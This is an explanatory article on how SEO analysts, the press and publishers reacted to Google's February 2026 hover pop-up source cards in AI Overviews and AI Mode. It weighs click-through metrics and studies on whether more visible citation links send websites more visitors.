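# Reactions to Google's February 2026 link pop-ups in AI Overviews and AI Mode

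## What Google changed in February 2026

On 17 February 2026 Google changed how its AI-written search answers link to their sources. Desktop users who hover over a link icon in an answer now see a card listing the web pages behind that passage, and Google made the icons more noticeable on computers and phones. Specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting pages found and clicked in search, mostly welcomed the change, while other commentators doubted it would send many people to websites.

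The change covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, and AI Mode had over a billion. Even a small change in how often these users click links would therefore send websites many more or fewer visitors.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google Search used to answer a query mainly with a ranked list of links, some paid and some unpaid. The unpaid links are called organic results. The user chose a link and left Google to read the page. An AI Overview is a text that Google's AI model Gemini writes in reply to the query, and Google places it at the top of some results pages. Someone who searches for how long to boil an egg may get the answer there, with a few links to supporting pages, called citation links. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May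 2024, and users cannot switch them off. Google explains in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that users can only pick a "Web" filter after searching, which shows a page of plain text links.

Google's systems first retrieve pages from its search index. The model then writes an answer based on those pages, and Google adds links to them. The model often runs extra searches too. In Google's example for site owners, when a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

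An AI answer can cite pages that the user would not have found in the ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026, just after the redesign. Almost 30% of the websites that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so the citation link was the only way to reach them from that page. The median AI Overview had eight citation links, and the maximum was 32.

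In the same study, an AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, so a person who types a full question will usually get a written answer. The 13.7% figure is a poor guide to Search as a whole because about half of the trending queries concerned sports.

AI Mode is a separate, chat-style search. Google launched it as an experiment in March 2025, initially for volunteers only, and designed it for questions that would otherwise take several searches, such as comparing products. The user types a question, reads an AI-written answer and can then ask follow-up questions. The answer replaces the list of results, so its links are the main way to reach other websites. Google says that when its systems have too little confidence in an AI answer, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead.

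Before February 2026 both products kept many of their source links to one side. For AI Overviews, Google added a panel of links to the right of the answer on desktop in August 2024, as it announced in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. On a phone, the user had to tap a group of small site icons at the upper right to see the same links. Google was also trying out link icons inside the text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Link Icon Citations For AI Overviews* (2024) describes how these worked in a test that July: a tap on the icon opened an overlay with the sources for that part of the answer, and only a second tap led to a website. (Search Engine Roundtable is a news blog about search that the web consultant Barry Schwartz runs.)

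Links in AI Mode were even less direct. As late as December 2025, clicking a link icon in the text normally only highlighted the matching entries in a list on the right, so the user then had to find a highlighted entry and click it.

### The hover pop-up

Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced the new design in a post on X with a screenshot. The Keyword's *Google makes links more visible in AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes small clusters of link icons in the screenshot, next to particular statements in an AI Overview. When the user hovers over a cluster, a card opens towards the right of the screen with a vertical list of source links. Each entry has the site's name, a short description of the page and a thumbnail image. Southern's *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews* also mentions favicons, the small site icons shown on browser tabs.

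The pop-up lets users see whose page a link leads to and roughly what the page is about before they decide whether to leave Google. It also saves a click in AI Mode, where users previously had to click an icon and then the source. Hovering now replaces the first click.

Phones have no cursor, so the hover pop-ups don't work on them. Stein promised mobile users "more descriptive and prominent link icons", which desktop users also got. If the pop-ups themselves bring more visits, traffic figures should show a gain on desktop but not on mobile, whereas better icons could increase visits on both.

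Google kept the side panel after adding the pop-up. In September 2026 it was testing a narrower version of the panel, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Thinner AI Overview Citations Panel* (2026) shows screenshots of both widths. A source can appear on the same screen in both the pop-up and the side panel, which stays in view.

Stein's only claim about results was that Google's testing showed the new design was "more engaging" and made it easier to reach good content across the web. The passage, which Search Engine Roundtable (2026) quotes, includes no figures, description of the test or definition of "engaging". The word might refer to clicks on sources, or equally to how often people opened the pop-ups or how long they spent with the answer. The design has a built-in advantage on the last two measures because the pop-ups open automatically, even when a cursor is only passing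 over a link. Google presumably knows how many more people, if any, went on to a website, but Stein did not report this in his post.

### Where the design came from

Stein had explained the thinking behind the change six months earlier. On 25 August 2025 he wrote on X that Google's "long term north star is to show more inline links" in AI Mode, meaning links within the text of an answer (Search Engine Journal, 2025). Google had by then launched carousels of source links within answers on desktop, and Stein said mobile would follow soon. Google was also training its model to predict where in an answer people would most likely want to click out, to check a source or read more.

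His reason was that users were more likely to click a link inside the answer when they had more context about it. This combines two ideas, which are to put more links in the text, where people are reading, and to tell people more about each link before they click.

Google worked on both that winter. On 1 December 2025 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025) reported a test that Brodie Clark of SERP Alert had spotted and filmed. In this version of AI Mode, resting the cursor on a link card laid the sources over the answer, and a variant used favicons. Nine days later Google made some of its experiments official. Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, announced more inline links in AI Mode, a new design for them, and "contextual introductions", short statements placed with a link to explain why it might be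 worth a visit. (Jaffer Zaidi heads Google's partnerships with news publishers.)

The hovering design then appeared in AI Overviews. On 3 February 2026, an X user named Harpreet posted a screenshot of a citation style that was new to him, and two others found it within days. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reproduced it on a desktop computer in New York. Placing the cursor over a link icon opened an overlay with cards for the sources for that line of text. Two weeks after Harpreet's post, Stein announced the rollout for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

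The February pop-up mainly follows the second idea in the August statement. It shows users which pages are behind an icon that would otherwise be a small grey mark at the end of a sentence, and it can list several pages that support one statement without filling the answer with links. It doesn't add any inline links. In May 2026, Google also added hover previews to single inline links.

Google's public claims about its link designs also changed over these eighteen months, in a way publishers may not have liked. In August 2024 the company wrote that links within the text of AI Overviews were "driving higher traffic to publisher sites". Stein said in August 2025 that people were more likely to click, and in February 2026 that the design was more engaging. None of the three claims came with figures. Only the last could be true if websites got no extra visits, though one should not read much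 into the choice of a word in a post on X.

### Impressions, clicks and shares

Publishers were already complaining because many of them depend on advertising, which earns money only when people visit their sites, and an AI answer can make the visit unnecessary. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher got 10% fewer visits through Google Search links over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

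Whether the pop-ups help is a question about clicks, and different ways of counting clicks can lead to opposite conclusions. An impression is one showing of a link to a user. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. Click share is the proportion of all clicks on a set of results pages that goes to one type of result, such as ads, organic results or citation links. A zero-click search ends without a click, but data firms differ on which clicks count, so their zero-click figures may not be comparable.

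An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose people search 1,000 times in January and 1,000 times in March for how to descale a kettle. Every results page has an AI Overview with one citation link, and nobody clicks more than once per search. In January the link is in plain view. By March it is behind an icon that 600 of the searchers open, and more people stop after reading the answer.

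| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks on results of all types | 500 | 300 |
| Impressions of the citation link | 1,000 | 600 |
| Clicks on the citation link | 50 | 36 |
| CTR of the citation link | 5% | 6% |
| Click share of the citation link | 10% | 12% |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 70% |

The cited site lost 28% of its visits from this search. Its CTR still rose because impressions fell faster than clicks, and its click share rose because clicks on everything else fell faster than its own. A search company could truthfully report either increase despite the lost visits.

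Visits can also rise while CTR falls. Suppose that in April the icon opens when the cursor is over it, and all 1,000 searchers see the link. If 40 of them click, the site gets more visits than in March, but its CTR is only 4%.

Search Console is Google's free tool that shows site owners their impressions and clicks in Search. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, a link in an AI Overview earns an impression only once the user has scrolled or expanded it into view. John Mueller of Google stated the rule more generally in a reply reported by Search Engine Roundtable, saying that if users have to "activate" something to see a link, the impression counts only when they do. A link inside a closed pop-up should therefore earn no impression until the pop-up opens, unless the same link is already visible in the side panel. Pop-ups that open easily would then raise impressions,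 and click-through rate (CTR) could drop even while visits grew. Hovering itself never counts as a click, since for most types of result Google counts only clicks that take the user off its own pages.

In February 2026, Search Console counted clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode in the same "Web" total as clicks on ordinary results, as Google's *AI features and your website* explains. Site owners could compare desktop with mobile, or one month with the next, but they could not tell which visits came from an AI answer or from a pop-up within one.

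## What SEO analysts, the press and publishers said

Nobody outside Google had click figures for the pop-ups in February 2026, so people who commented in the first week were guessing how users would behave. Most had only Stein's three-sentence post, his screenshot and what they saw on their own screens.

### The welcome

The reaction that trade outlets quoted most came from Lily Ray, an SEO consultant at the marketing agency Amsive. She wrote on X on 17 February that she had been seeing the new cards too and was "REALLY hoping it sticks!" Google tests many link designs and drops some of them. Ray didn't say in the post whether she expected the cards to bring websites more visitors.

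The day after the announcement, Barry Schwartz wrote on Search Engine Roundtable that the cards should make people more likely to click through to websites, "at least more than the older version". Even a small increase in clicks would make this true. Schwartz added that he would love to see the data. On 9 February, while Google was still testing the cards, he had asked in Search Engine Roundtable (2026) whether any of Google's experiments with more clickable links worked. Google published no answer in the following week.

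Schwartz also wrote that many others considered the cards an improvement, but Ray's was the only post he showed. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs*, a round-up of that week's search news, also quotes only Ray in its passage on the industry's reaction. Schwartz and Ray are well known in the field and may have judged its mood correctly. Still, the published evidence that SEO specialists in general liked the pop-ups comes from very few people.

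Some technology writers were also pleased. In *Google is making source links a bit more clickable in AI Overviews*, Schoon, of the news site 9to5Google, recalled that critics had accused Google of "burying" links to the web, and called any change that made links more prominent "absolutely welcome". Schoon did not forecast traffic.

Another writer liked the pop-ups because they make AI answers easier to check, not because of their effect on websites' traffic. *Fact-checking Google's AI Overviews just got a little easier*, excerpted on Briefly, a site that collects other outlets' articles, is by someone who always checks an AI answer's sources because the AI can be wrong. The pop-up immediately shows which pages Google cites for a statement. A site name and short description may show that a source is unsuitable, such as a hobbyist's video cited for a drug dose, but readers still have to open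 the page to find out whether it supports the statement. People who check answers carefully would therefore also visit the sites.

### Forecasts with conditions

Matt Southern, who covered the announcement for Search Engine Journal on the day, pointed out the phrase "more engaging" and wrote that the industry would have to measure over time whether more clicks reached publishers. He also cited a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked a link in the AI summary in just 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. If that figure is right, doubling the rate would still leave 98% of such visits without a click on a source.

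Southern was more positive in his weekly round-up. He argued that small citations had been easy to miss, whereas a preview card gives users enough information to decide whether to click, and that this "changes the calculus for publishers" who wonder how much traffic AI results send. He cited no new data on the pop-ups. The round-up's overall theme was gloomier, as Southern saw attention and clicks moving away from organic results in several ways. Its introduction mentions text ads gaining click share that same week.

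The most detailed forecast came from Exposure Ninja, an agency that sells SEO services. *Will Google's New AI Hover Links Actually Increase CTR?* (2026) presents the views of the agency's chief executive, Charlie Marchant, who had tried the cards in dozens of searches. Marchant first argued that the panel on the right had been easy to ignore, but a card that opens in the middle of the screen, under the user's cursor, is hard to miss.

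Marchant thought that whether the user then clicks depends on the search. It considered higher click-through rates "very possible" for research such as comparing accounting software for a company, when someone may have many tabs open and want more than a summary. The agency expected little change when the AI Overview completely answers a factual question. It also said that only about 35% of searches are on desktop, so the pop-ups cannot affect the other 65%. It presented this as good news for firms that sell to other businesses, because their buyers mostly search from computers at work.

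Unlike most of the reactions, Marchant's forecast could be proved wrong by later data. If Marchant is right, clicks from AI Overviews should rise on desktop, mainly for long, research-heavy searches. Trying dozens of searches oneself can show what the cards look like and where they open, but not what other people do when they see one.

Exposure Ninja also has a commercial reason to find the cards important. Its article offers readers a free website review and recommends paid tools, some through links that earn the agency a fee. It says the cards "should settle the question" of whether optimising for AI search is worth the money, but near the end it says that a dramatic rise in click-through rates "remains to be seen". These statements are consistent only if appearing in a card is valuable without a click. The agency argues that it is, because users will remember and trust a brand they have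 seen there, but gives no figures. A client who got no extra visits could not use Search Console to check whether users remembered or trusted its brand.

The agency also mentions that the headline, image and description in a card may be enough for users to "satisfy their curiosity", in which case the site would lose a visit. For example, a user who wants to know who says a certain mattress is good for back pain can now see the source on the card and keep reading the answer.

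In *Are Link Previews in AI Overviews the Solution to Traffic Recovery?*, Macy Storm of SEO.com, another SEO company, expected a small gain at best. She called the cards a "minor tweak" or a "positive micro-optimization" that makes sources easier to find and may bring some clicks out of curiosity. But she wrote that many people won't click, "regardless of link formatting", if the summary has already given them what they came for. She also expected any gain to go to the sites that an AI Overview cites, putting them further ahead of those it leaves out. Like Exposure Ninja, she concluded that businesses should take optimising for AI search more seriously, but she also advised them not to rely on Google alone.

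### Doubts about traffic

PhoneArena's *Google is changing AI overviews in search results* was much less positive. It called the redesign a "minor fix" and said most websites would probably see no increase in traffic. Google would still take the answer from websites and show it directly under the search box, and it had not shortened or limited the answers to give people a reason to leave. A site would gain only if users clicked in the pop-up.

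The writer also didn't see the point of a pop-up when the side panel already showed the same sources. He could think of only one use for it, in a very long answer where the user may have scrolled some way down. Marchant had concluded that the pop-up was needed because people ignored the panel. The two disagree about why so few people click. A card under the cursor should help if users don't notice the links, but showing the links again will make little difference if users have seen them and don't want them.

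PhoneArena asked its readers whether the changes would help websites, and 59 of the 64 who voted (about 92%) chose "No, and Google is very aware of that fact". Two expected more traffic, and three chose a milder "no". The voters were self-selected, two of the three possible answers were negative, and PhoneArena had accused AI Overviews of robbing sites of traffic in the headline of the article above the poll. The poll shows that some of PhoneArena's readers distrusted Google, but it is no use as a forecast. The article's writer was less certain: he said the change was perhaps a step in the right direction and supposed that everyone would know in a couple of months.

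### How the press explained Google's motive

Stein described the new design and said it had done well in testing. Many of the articles about his post brought up publishers, lost traffic or regulators, none of which he had mentioned.

ITdaily's *Google makes links more visible in AI mode following criticism from publishers* opens with publishers' complaints about declining traffic, without naming a publisher. APH Networks' *Google boosts visibility of links in AI search results after backlash* reposts a PCWorld report that says the change followed heavy criticism. Both headlines give the order of events correctly, but most readers will take "after backlash" to mean "because of the backlash", and neither article gives evidence for that. Ammon News' *Google's AI search results will make links more obvious*, which republishes a report from The Verge, mentions the concerns about traffic, but not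 in the headline.

In an article on its website, The Keyword first wrote that making links more visible "could be a response" to scrutiny from regulators and the industry. A question-and-answer recap at the end of the article states as fact that Google made the change in response to publishers' concerns, but nothing in between supports the firmer wording.

Briefly's *Google Hands Some Traffic Back to Websites With Pop-Up Links*, a summary of an ExtremeTech article, goes further in its headline by reporting that websites are regaining traffic, though its text says only that the changes aim to help them do so. Google had not claimed that traffic was returning, and nobody else had measured it.

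ITdaily and APH Networks also made Stein's remark about testing sound firmer. Both left out "more engaging", the vague wording that had made Southern cautious, and reported only that internal tests showed people could find web content more easily.

In *Google AI results will display links more prominently*, Drecksler (2026) wrote that Google probably wanted to appease publishers and regulators. He noted that in December 2025 the European Union began investigating whether Google broke competition rules by using publishers' content in AI search without appropriate compensation or a way to refuse. His inference is reasonable, since a company under such an investigation has good reason to look generous with links. Marchant also suspected that Google wanted to reduce criticism, but Exposure Ninja added that Google needs websites to keep producing material for its answers. The agency also saw the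 pop-ups as part of a wider trend, as ChatGPT and Perplexity increasingly show sources beside their answers. PhoneArena cited a commenter on Stein's post who compared the pop-up to how Microsoft's Copilot handles links.

Stein had set out his plan for more links within AI answers in August 2025, about four months before the European investigation began, so the investigation can't have started the work, though it may have sped it up. Publishers' complaints are older and could have played a part from the beginning. When Google extended the hover previews to single links in May 2026, it said that people hesitate to click a link when they don't know where it leads, according to Search Engine Journal. That is a sensible reason for the February cards too, but Google may also have wanted to quiet its critics. Outsiders can't tell from this how much each motive mattered. Knowing that wouldn't show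 whether the cards work, either, because a design Google made to protect its reputation could still bring websites more visits.

### Publishers' own reactions

No large publisher or publishers' trade body is known to have commented on the pop-ups, although one may have. Articles about a backlash could give the impression that publishers had responded to them, but the criticism that ITdaily and PCWorld reported was about AI Overviews and AI Mode in general, and publishers had made it before Google announced the pop-ups.

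Paul Drecksler, who runs Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter with more than 20,000 readers, called the new links "scraps" for publishers on 23 February. He imagined a site that used to get 10,000 visitors a day from Google and now gets 1,000, and said the links might bring it 2,000, "at least for the time being". Drecksler counts himself among the publishers who have long put up with Google's changing demands because the traffic was worth it.

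Drecksler's invented numbers illustrate a different objection from PhoneArena's. Even if the pop-ups doubled a site's visits from Google, which is far more than Schwartz had predicted, Drecksler considered it a bad deal because the site would still be 80% below where it started. People can therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about the new design, depending on whether they compare it with the old one or with Google Search before AI answers. Drecksler also thought that Google might suffer in the end, because its AI answers depend on publishers' pages and publishers who get no visitors have less reason to let Google use them.

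Several of the journalists had a similar stake, since 9to5Google and PhoneArena carry advertising and need visitors. But they wrote as reporters and reviewers, and did not say what had happened to their sites' traffic.

On the day of Stein's announcement, others in advertising and publishing were criticising Google over a different issue, its explanation that it is technically hard to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews, according to the digital marketing news site PPC Land. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, quoted John Shehata, who runs the search analytics company Newzdash, but he was discussing the carousels of news articles that Google places inside some AI Overviews, not the pop-ups. He called the carousels "a double-edged sword for publishers".

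### How Schwartz's view changed

Schwartz, who had welcomed the February cards, kept writing about Google's links for the rest of the year. Five weeks after the rollout, the search consultant Brodie Clark spotted Google testing similar cards in AI Mode on links that had previously taken users straight to a website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) quotes Clark's complaint that the user now "has to click again" to get there. The February cards had saved AI Mode users a click. Schwartz guessed that Google wanted its links to look consistent, and he expected the new cards to bring websites less traffic.

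He was still positive in May, when Google announced five more changes to its links. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026), he wrote that he had liked the ones he had seen in testing and was glad Google was releasing them.

Schwartz had lost patience by October, when Google had just announced more links in AI answers, some of them higher up, and, for certain searches, one or two links to the page that best fits the request. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Schwartz (2026) commended Google for trying but wrote that its attempts to get people to click through from AI answers seemed to "continue to fail". He had no more click data than when he wrote his hopeful assessment in February, and he blamed Google for that. By then Google was giving site owners reports on how their pages did in its AI answers, but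 the reports left out clicks. When Schwartz asked about this, Google told him it was still working with website owners to find out which insights would help them most and would add more metrics over time. Schwartz replied in the article that site owners want clicks, which he called the number one metric for Google's own advertising business too.

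## Whether a more visible link gets more clicks

The people who expected the pop-ups to bring websites more visitors rarely set out their reasoning in full. Pieced together from what Google, Marchant and Southern wrote, it goes roughly like this:

1. Users overlook the small links in AI answers.
2. Users who do notice a link hesitate to click because they can't tell where it leads.
3. A card with the site's name and a description removes both obstacles.
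4. The links in the card lead to publishers' websites.
5. Publishers therefore get more clicks.

The argument also assumes that some people still want to visit a website after reading the answer, which PhoneArena and Storm doubted. Even if some do, the evidence for the argument's steps is patchy.

### Whether users notice the links

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 36 people looked on imitation Google results pages while they did ten search tasks in a Melbourne laboratory. On average, they spent 27 seconds per page looking at the AI Overview and 15 seconds looking at the ordinary results, although the results took up 2.7 times as much space.

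The researchers removed the citation links from the answers because the links complicated the eye tracking, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed them. But in written comments on how far they trusted the AI Overviews, four participants objected that the AI did not cite its sources, and eight mentioned a need to check its summaries. Better links could plausibly attract people like these, but nobody knows how many Google users are like them.

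*The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, published in the search marketer Kevin Indig's newsletter Growth Memo, recorded the screens and spoken comments of 70 Americans as they did eight tasks on Google before the redesign. On phones, 19% of participants clicked a link icon or linked text in an AI Overview. The desktop figure for clicks inside the answer was 7.4%. Desktop answers had almost no linked text, and the main way to reach other sites was an icon that the newsletter calls "somewhat confusing".

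This fits the idea that people click less when links are hard to see, but the numbers are small. The study had 42 participants on phones and 27 on desktop, so if both percentages are shares of participants, they represent eight people on phones and two on desktop. Clicking an icon also did not necessarily lead to a website, because at the time it opened the side panel of sources, as Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews* explains. Two companies that sell websites links and visibility in AI answers sponsored the study.

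The median participant scrolled through only 30% of the AI Overview, so a link near the end is unlikely to be clicked, however visible it is. Google has recently been placing links lower. *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reports figures from Peec AI, a company that tracks AI answers. The first inline link appeared in the opening third of the text in 76.8% of AI Overviews on 21 September 2026, but in only 51.8% by 20 November. Links could therefore get fewer clicks even with more visible icons, if Google moves them to where fewer people read.

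The pop-up does little to help people notice a link. *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, a 2025 experiment with different ways of showing a chatbot's sources, rates hover cards low in visibility but high in accessibility, because users see no details until they move the cursor to the citation and then see them at once. It rates a sidebar aligned with the text high on both. Marchant is right that a card under the cursor is hard to miss, but only people who have already moved the cursor to the link see it. For people who overlook links, the more prominent icons, which phones also got, should matter more than the cards.

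Designers also can't count on people to open what a page hides. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people tried an academic search engine that showed the first four lines of an AI summary, and they rarely expanded it. But in Growth Memo's study, 88% of users clicked "show more" to see the rest of a Google answer. Hovering takes less effort than clicking, so more people should open the cards than opened the old panel, though some may do so by accident.

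The best support for the view that more visible links get more clicks is Google's claim in August 2024 that links within the text were sending publishers more traffic. Google presented this as an early result of an experiment, and showing different links to different users is the right way to test whether the links make a difference. But the experiment tested adding links to the text, which the February pop-ups did not do.

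### What a preview does

Google gave no figures for its explanation that people hesitate over a link when they don't know where it leads. There is slightly more evidence from its May 2026 update, when it began labelling links to news sites that the user subscribes to. In early testing, people were "significantly more likely" to click links with the label, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Search Now Shows More Links*. So telling people about a link can get them to click it. But subscribers have already paid for the site and know they can read the article, which isn't true of people who see a card about an unfamiliar website.

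A card can also discourage people from clicking. Participants in Growth Memo's study chose a well-known brand or a government or university site first 58% of the time when one was among the links. They skipped even trusted sites if the preview text in the ordinary results looked off-topic, and they hesitated over medical and money questions when the AI Overview cited brands they didn't know.

Suppose a card about knee pain lists a hospital, a forum and a small physiotherapist's blog. Someone who would once have clicked an unlabelled link and landed on the blog can now see the hospital's name and go there instead, which moves a visit from one site to the other without adding to the total. If people choose by reputation, the well-known sites that an AI Overview cites will get most of any gain in clicks.

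For other users, the card will be enough, as Exposure Ninja suspected in February. Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when a user clicks nothing because the results page has already met their need. It is hard to detect, even for a search company. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that Microsoft built to tell successful searches from failed ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1, it scored 0.75 on all the searches in the test but only 0.68 on those without a click. Google has good reason to count a satisfied reader of a card as a success, even though the website gets no visit.

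### Hovering, clicking and staying

A user has to notice a link, hover over it and click it before the website gets a visit, and then has to stay for the visit to be worth much. People can drop out at each step, so a design that improves one step may have no effect on the next.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how often 12 undergraduates hovered over references and how often they clicked them while using nine AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Hovering was more common than clicking throughout. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

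The study had only twelve students and did not include Google Search. But the researchers asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, which should have made them more eager to check sources than someone looking up a recipe. Even so, they usually didn't open a source, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

Stein's phrase "more engaging" could therefore be true even if only hovering increased. For example, out of 1,000 desktop searchers, 30 might click the icon in the old design, and 10 of those might go on to a website. In the new design, 200 might open a card by hovering, and again 10 might go on. Far more people would have engaged with the links, but websites would get no additional visits. The share going on to a website would probably be smaller with the new design, because clicking an icon takes more interest than moving a cursor across it.

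Google also calls clicks from results pages with AI Overviews "higher quality" in its guidance for site owners. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said in October 2025 that some of the clicks AI Overviews had replaced were "bounce clicks", from people who opened a page and quickly returned to the results. Search Engine Journal notes that she gave no data for this.

The pop-ups could have a similar effect, because a user can rule out an unsuitable page before opening it. Visits would then be fewer but longer. That might suit a shop, since people who leave at once buy nothing. It would suit a news site that relies on advertising less, because a visitor can see an advert even on a short visit.

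### Pew's study of Google searches

On the day of the announcement, Southern cited a finding that people clicked on a source in 1% of visits. The figure comes from the best-known study of what people do after seeing an AI Overview, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later wrote up the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*.

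The participants made 91,121 visits to Google Search pages in March 2025. In April the researchers reran the participants' 68,879 different searches and saved the results. 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. To find out what each person did after a search, the researchers compared the next address in the browsing record with the links on the saved page.

| What the user did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without |
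|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the AI Overview | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the links.

Of 1,000 visits to a page without an AI Overview, 150 lead to a click. Of 1,000 visits to a page with one, 80 lead to a click on an ordinary result and 10 to a click on a source in the answer, for a total of 90. To make up the difference of 60, clicks on sources would have to rise sevenfold, from 10 to 70, while clicks on ordinary results held steady. Doubling clicks on sources would recover only 10 of the 60.

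The hover pop-ups would have to do even better than that, because they work only on desktop. Suppose 35% of searches are on desktop, as Exposure Ninja said, and people click sources equally often on phones and computers. Then 3.5 of the 10 source clicks come from desktop, and that number would have to rise about eighteenfold, to 63.5. Nearly one in five desktop visits would have to end in a click on a source.

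Some new clicks on sources would also replace clicks on ordinary results. In Xu and colleagues' data, about 70% of the websites that AI Overviews cited also appeared on the first page of results. If a user visits one of these sites through the card instead of the result below it, the site gains no extra visit.

This sum is only an illustration, because the searches that produce AI Overviews differ from those that don't. Without the AI Overviews, Google might have sent websites more or fewer than 150 clicks. In Pew's data, 53% of searches with ten or more words produced an AI Overview, compared with 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of their bank, for example, wants the bank's website and will almost certainly click, and rarely sees an AI Overview. A person asking how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked anything even before AI Overviews existed.

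Chapekis and colleagues partly allowed for this with a statistical model that adjusted for each person's habits, the length of the query and whether it was a question. For simple queries, the odds of a click on a result were still about half as high when an AI Overview was present. The difference shrank as queries got longer, and long queries bring up AI Overviews most often. The model could not account for what a person was looking for, and the researchers make no causal claim.

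The sevenfold increase is also an unfair test of the pop-ups, because the hopeful argument would be right even if clicks on sources rose only from 10 to 12 and nothing else changed. Publishers would still be far from where Drecksler wanted them.

Google rejected the study, saying it used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *AI Overviews lead to fewer clicked links*. Google also said that it sent billions of clicks to websites every day and had not seen significant drops in overall traffic.

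Google didn't explain in its statement how the queries were skewed. Pew used a panel recruited by sampling home addresses, which is a better basis than most click studies have. But people who let researchers track their browsing may be unusual, and the data cover one month in one country. Google's point about overall traffic doesn't contradict Pew's finding, because total clicks can hold steady if people search more often, even while each search with an AI Overview produces fewer.

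Pew's method gives better reasons to doubt the exact 1%. Pew saved at most three sources per AI Overview, so it could miss a click on a fourth. It also saved them weeks after the searches, and the same query can return different citation cards a minute later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025). Both problems would make the true rate higher than 1%. But Pew also credited the AI Overview with any click on a page that appeared both there and in the ordinary results, which would make the true rate lower. Even if the true rate were 3%, clicks on sources would still be rare.

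### Where the links lead

The pop-up cards list source pages, so clicking one should take the user to a website. But AI answers also contain links that open another Google page, and users may not be able to tell the two kinds of link apart.

In spring 2025 Google began turning some words in AI Overviews into links to its own search results. It told Search Engine Roundtable that April that the links helped people "explore topics and discover relevant websites" and that people had found them helpful in testing. It also said that AI Overviews still had prominent links to the web and that it was adding more.

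Search Engine Journal's *Google Links To Itself* reports an analysis by SE Ranking, an SEO software company, of 141,507 AI Overviews for searches in four US states and Washington, D.C. Of these, 43% contained links to Google's own results, typically four to six each. Anyone who clicked one of these links engaged with a link in an AI answer but did not visit a publisher's site. Under Pew's rules, such a click counted as continuing to search Google.

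A user whose click opens another Google search might still reach a website from there, but Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google*, a critique by an SEO company, shows how this can fail. A search for whether Milwaukee, a maker of power tools, offers a lifetime warranty produced an answer with four links, including one on the words "Warranty Process". None led to Milwaukee's warranty page. They opened further Google searches with mostly irrelevant results, including a page full of adverts for batteries. This is a single search chosen by a critic, but it shows how a user could click a clearly visible link to find the publisher's page and still not reach it.

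Google was trying out more such links after the pop-ups arrived. In September 2026 Gagan Ghotra posted a video of ordinary-looking links at the bottom of an AI Overview that took the user into AI Mode, and described them as a test. *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that these links prompt follow-up questions. Three days later, *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that Google itself describes several kinds of link display inside AI Overviews, with different destinations.

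Links to other websites may also have become more common. In *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links*, Schwartz (2026) passed on a Peec AI chart in which the share of AI Overviews with external links in the answer jumped from almost nothing to over 25%. Schwartz, who disclosed a small investment in the company, wrote that this didn't "feel" right to him.

The chart is also hard to reconcile with Peec AI's other finding from the same week, that 76.8% of AI Overviews had an inline link in the first third of the text. The two counts probably measure different things. The larger one may include citation icons or links to Google's own pages, or leave out answers without links. Until Peec AI explains the difference, neither figure reliably shows how many links in AI answers lead to publishers.

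Links that leave Google Search often lead to very large sites. In Pew's data, Wikipedia, YouTube (which Google owns) and Reddit together accounted for 15% of the sources in AI Overviews. News organisations made up 5% of the links, according to Fortune (2025). If people clicked all sources equally often, news sites would get one click from about every 2,000 visits to pages with an AI Overview. Doubling the clicks on sources would raise that to one in 1,000.

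## Whether people click once they have the answer

PhoneArena and Storm doubted the pop-ups because people mostly search to find something out. They used to do that by visiting websites, but if the AI Overview has already told them what they wanted to know, a more visible link gives them no reason to visit one. Someone who has just read that a hard-boiled egg takes ten minutes won't open a recipe site just because its name and picture are on a card.

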